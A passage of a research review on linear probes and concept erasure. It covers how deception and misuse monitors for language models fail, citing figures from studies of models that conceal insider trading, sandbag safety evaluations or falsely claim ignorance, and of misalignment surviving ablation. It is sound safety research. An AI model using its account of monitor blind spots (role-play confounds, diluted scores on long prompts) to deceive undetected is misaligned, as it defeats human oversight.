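The advantage disappeared on the full data set, with all 28 professions and their natural link to gender. After retraining, accuracy was 81.6% with SPLICE, with LEACE and with no removal, and 81.5% with SAL. This supports Ravfogel's claim in one respect, since removal did almost no harm to the main task. But the gap between the sexes in how often the classifier recognised members of a profession fell only from 14.2 percentage points to about 13.

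Preserving covariance doesn't guarantee that a frozen model will behave as before. Holsteg and colleagues applied LEACE and SPLICE to the last layer of Llama language models to stop stereotypes about professions from affecting the choice between "he" and "she" while keeping factual cues, such as the word "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a profession's factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7. LEACE reduced this multiplier to 12.1, while SPLICE, which was meant to preserve the factual cue, raised it to 24.3. Both methods cut the stereotype multiplier from 3.6 to about 0.8, where 1 would mean no effect.

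### Information left within each class

The conflict that He and colleagues proved still applies to SPLICE. Because SPLICE keeps the task covariance, it must leave some linear information about the concept inside at least one task class whenever the task and concept labels are correlated.

He and colleagues measured this leftover information in image representations. One data set had 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. The two labels agreed on 89% of the images. After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly at chance on the data used to fit the eraser, so LEACE would have passed a standard check. They then trained attackers that were given the diagnosis, and measured how often these ranked an image with a tube above one without when both patients had the same diagnosis. Guessing gives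 0.5. The attackers scored 0.771 after LEACE, compared with 0.870 before. Logistic regression alone reached 0.606, so much of the remaining information could be recovered only by a non-linear attacker. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the average score after LEACE was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the encoder.

The measured damage to the main task also depended on the type of classifier. On the same scale, a linear classifier's ability to detect a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731 after LEACE, while a small neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Most of the diagnostic information had survived in a form that linear classifiers couldn't use. Kumar and colleagues also used linear classifiers to measure INLP's damage, so the accuracy losses they found may overstate how much information INLP destroyed.

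SPLICE did not help on the X-rays. For retrained linear readers, its results were within 0.009 of LEACE's, as the theorem about shared kernels implies. Removing only the covariance within each diagnosis brought the linear classifier back to 0.865, and the attackers did about as well as after LEACE (0.767).

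## Probes that monitor large language models for deception and misuse

A safety monitor uses a probe to raise an alarm, whereas removal methods use one to change the network. Developers collect a language model's activations on, for example, honest and deceptive answers, train a probe to tell them apart, and run it on new answers. The probe usually scores each token (a word or piece of a word), and a rule such as averaging combines those scores into one for the whole answer. If that score passes a threshold, the system can block the answer or send it for review.

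Most studies grade these monitors by AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 1 means the probe ranks every deceptive answer above every honest one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the probe tends to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one to decide which answers to flag. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers produces about ten false alarms for each deceptive answer, even if the probe catches every deceptive answer.

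### Which 2022 warnings apply to a monitor

The warning about accuracy also applies to deception probes. High accuracy on familiar data doesn't show whether a probe detects deception or something that accompanied deception in that data. A probe trained on a small data set is more likely to detect the latter. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, point out that many directions fit the training data when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

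A monitor only has to predict well, whereas removing a concept requires the right direction, because deleting a correlated one damages something else. If deceptive answers were always longer than honest ones, a probe that measured length would be a good monitor. It would fail once users asked for long honest answers or the model told short lies. The harm from a correlated feature therefore depends on how often the correlation fails to hold in use, which only tests on new kinds of data can show.

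### Deception probes

The favourable case is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave a model the same factual statement as its answer under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. They trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each answer, so the text used might include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that would make the sentence true or false.

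The probe transferred well from this simple training to quite different tests. Its AUC was above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). But it also flagged some completely honest answers as deceptive.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B with ten deception data sets, where its average AUC was only 0.689. They then wrote new pairs of instructions, many aimed at a particular type of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The best single probe, which they chose on held-out examples from three of the data sets, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each data set raised the average to 0.797.

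The larger figure is an upper bound, because they picked each of those probes after seeing its results on the data set it was chosen for. Almost a third of the gain came from one data set, where the original probe scored 0.374 and the best replacement 0.697. But luck doesn't fully explain the advantage of matching, because when they chose a probe using half of a data set, it ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. On artificial data with a known type of deception, the matched probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases, though it was among the best three in only 8.

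They also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of an answer. The result is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it. The instruction is the only difference between the two classes in training, so a probe that merely detected which instruction the model had received would be just as sensitive to the instruction's wording. The original probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, which suggests that it had partly learned to detect role-play.

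A hypothetical test shows how to tell whether a probe detects deception or only role-play. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. In 450 it deceives someone while playing a character, and in another 450 it answers honestly as an ordinary assistant. The other 100 break this pattern, with 50 honest answers in character and 50 deceptive answers out of character. A probe that detects only role-play gets the first 900 right and the last 100 wrong, so it is 90% accurate. A probe that detects deception with a 10% error rate in every group is also 90% accurate, but it gets 90 of the last 100 right. Kumar, Tan and Sharma's 2022 spuriousness score relies on the same kind of exceptions.

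### Tests that separate truth from its correlates

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran tests of this kind on eight published probes. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half were true answers from the ordinary assistant, and half were false answers that the model gave in character, for example as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician.

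In their first test, each answer follows the system prompt (the instructions that set the model's role) under which the model produced it. A probe could pass this test just by recognising the persona prompt. The second test therefore puts the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. Another test sets truth against obedience. The model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, with "[11]", which is wrong but obedient. These are AUCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

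| What the probe's training data contrast | Each answer's own prompt | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after a truth or a lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
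| True and false factual statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They added training questions that come with an order to answer wrongly, and included both a right and a wrong answer to each, labelled by truth. In those examples, the obedient answer is the false one. They designed the probe to pass the obedience test, so its perfect score there is only weak evidence that breaking the correlation between obedience and truth in training helped. Its improvement on the persona answers is stronger evidence.

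This approach only deals with correlates that someone has thought of. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt, so something those tests didn't cover must have caused the low score.

Whether a monitor has failed also depends on its purpose. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement made in character as a lie if the ordinary assistant would contradict it, because users see the same falsehood either way. Natarajan and colleagues want probes that don't flag harmless role-play. A monitor that ignores false statements made in character would fail the first standard but might meet the second.

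The wording of an answer can also cause a probe to misclassify it. Al Zami and colleagues studied lies in which a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. They averaged a model's activations while it played deceptive characters, did the same for honest characters, and used the difference as a direction for detecting lies. One such direction, built from characters who deny or admit what they know, flagged 88% of the lies on Llama 3.3 70B, but also 95% of honest statements of ignorance. On replies that all read "I do not know the answer.", the role-play directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, no better than the best random directions.

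They then built a direction without role-play, by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. On the identical replies, this direction scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, above the range of scores from random directions. It narrowly exceeded that range on Qwen and did not exceed it on Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. The lies and honest denials also answered different questions, so even the positive results may reflect more than whether the model knew the answer.

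Al Zami and colleagues also show that a good AUC can be misleading. One ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.936 on the false denials, but it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to everyday requests. When they instead set a separate threshold for each data set, so that each detector flagged 1% of the honest answers in that set, none of the six detectors caught half the lies on any of the four models.

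### Is there a better direction to find?

Poor transfer could mean that the activations contain no general signal of deception, or that the probe gives too much weight to other features. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found evidence for the second explanation. They trained a probe on role-play deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on other kinds. Its AUC was 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging.

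They then represented the activations by their 100 main directions of variation in the role-play data and searched for small sets of these directions that transferred well. With about 15 directions, a probe whose weights still came only from role-play data reached 0.929 on insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. The directions that the original probe weighted most heavily did no better than the full representation. This resembles the 2022 lemma, in which the probe also relies on other features even though sufficient ones are available.

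The search used labelled examples of the new kinds of deception, which a developer may not have. To choose directions without them, Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each direction from the answers that scored highest and lowest on it, and to rate how well it should generalise. The directions with the best ratings reached 0.881 on insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars did not remove any direction to see whether the model used it, so their results show how well the directions predict deception, but not what causes the model's behaviour.

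### Probes for harmful requests

Misuse monitors examine the user's request instead of the model's answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate one set of malicious prompts from one set of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets, but they detected between 0% and 43% of malicious prompts from two other collections, depending on the model and the training set.

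Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by making the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When Wang and colleagues reworded harmless prompts of this kind to remove the typical phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

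Another of their arguments is weaker. A simple classifier based on word counts did almost as well as the probes on familiar data, which shows that the data sets are easy to separate by vocabulary, but not that the probes separated them that way. The rewording test is better evidence, although it would have been more complete if they had also reworded the harmful prompts and checked whether the probes still detected them. The training data also made the error more likely, because nearly every prompt phrased like an attack was an attack, so the probes could do well in training without distinguishing phrasing from harm.

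In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on data that breaks this link. The probes were built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their training data included harmless security questions that look like attacks. The researchers tested the probes on several kinds of data that differed from the training data, and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify the same requests.

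| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on harmless security questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 10.1% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 14.1% |

The failure on very long prompts need not involve a correlated feature. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, averaging over all tokens gives it only 1/9,000 of the weight. The redesigned probe scores windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, so the rest of the prompt doesn't dilute the score of a harmful passage. This probe was trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much. Taking the highest score can increase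 false alarms on longer prompts, because there are more chances for one to occur. One variant flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, while the redesigned probe flagged 1.2%.

Kramár and colleagues say this work informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. Their published figures come from test sets, not live traffic, so they don't show how often those probes are wrong in use.

### The case for imperfect monitors

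The defenders' simplest argument is that a probe adds very little computation, because the monitored model has already computed its activations. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language-model classifier needs, which makes it practical to check every request.

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash using two thresholds. The system allows requests that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. When Flash classified 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty was large. Flash can correct the probe's errors between the thresholds, but not those where a correlated feature pushes the score past the wrong threshold, because those requests never reach Flash. Also sending Flash a random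 sample of the requests outside the thresholds would reveal some of these errors.

Third, the defenders argue that developers can test a probe on shifted data before relying on it, as Google did, and then change its design or training examples. The long-prompt failure was severe, but Google found it through ordinary testing and largely fixed it with a new design.

Such testing is harder when the behaviour is rare, because there may be only a few confirmed examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, cite the 2022 paper only as background on using probes to interpret a model's internal states. They found that with one to ten dishonest answers, adding hundreds of honest ones raised the AUC of their five best probes by an average of 0.055 over balanced training. In a separate test on spam, doubling the number of spam messages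 with examples written by a language model helped, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made the probes worse. They suggest that the probes had begun to learn the style of the machine-written messages, which would mean the remedy had introduced another correlated feature.

### Removing concepts from language models for safety

Some safety researchers remove concepts from models, and the 2022 warnings about removal are more directly relevant to their work. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed concept ablation fine-tuning. According to Yoo and Skapars, it uses automated plain-language descriptions to identify concepts inside a model, then ablates them during fine-tuning to reduce misaligned behaviour. One target for such methods is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too.

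*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a related method on Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf gave the model the same text after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful, then took a few directions from the difference in activations. Deleting these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while deleting the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

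The 2022 proofs don't cover this method, because its directions don't come from a trained classifier, but the warning about collateral damage still applies. Deletion also removed the narrow habit of giving bad advice that fine-tuning was supposed to teach the model (from 0.902 to 0.000 on Nadaf's measure). Giving reckless advice may be part of what Nadaf removed, in which case the loss is not a side effect, but the experiment can't separate the two possibilities. The random control is also limited, as in amnesic probing, because it matched the number of directions but not how much of the model's activity they carried.

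The warning that a concept can survive removal applies most clearly to models that are already misaligned. When Nadaf deleted the persona directions while a fine-tuned model was answering, this removed only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also edited a model's weights so that they could no longer write along these directions. Adding the directions back to the activations restored misalignment at the same strength as in an unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the directions again from the edited model, about 97% of the result lay in the space the edit was meant to clear.

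In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) chose which features to target by experiment rather than by correlation. They found candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept a feature only if pushing it one way made a normal model misaligned and pushing it the other way made a misaligned model behave better. This answers part of the 2022 criticism, because a feature that merely accompanies misalignment should fail the test, though one that passes may also serve other functions in the model.

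During fine-tuning, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised the model for moving these features in the harmful direction. Averaged over six kinds of bad training data, misalignment fell by 93%, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4% and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The side effects were therefore much smaller than in Nadaf's experiment. But misalignment returned with longer training, and they found signs that it had moved to other features or layers that the penalty did not cover.
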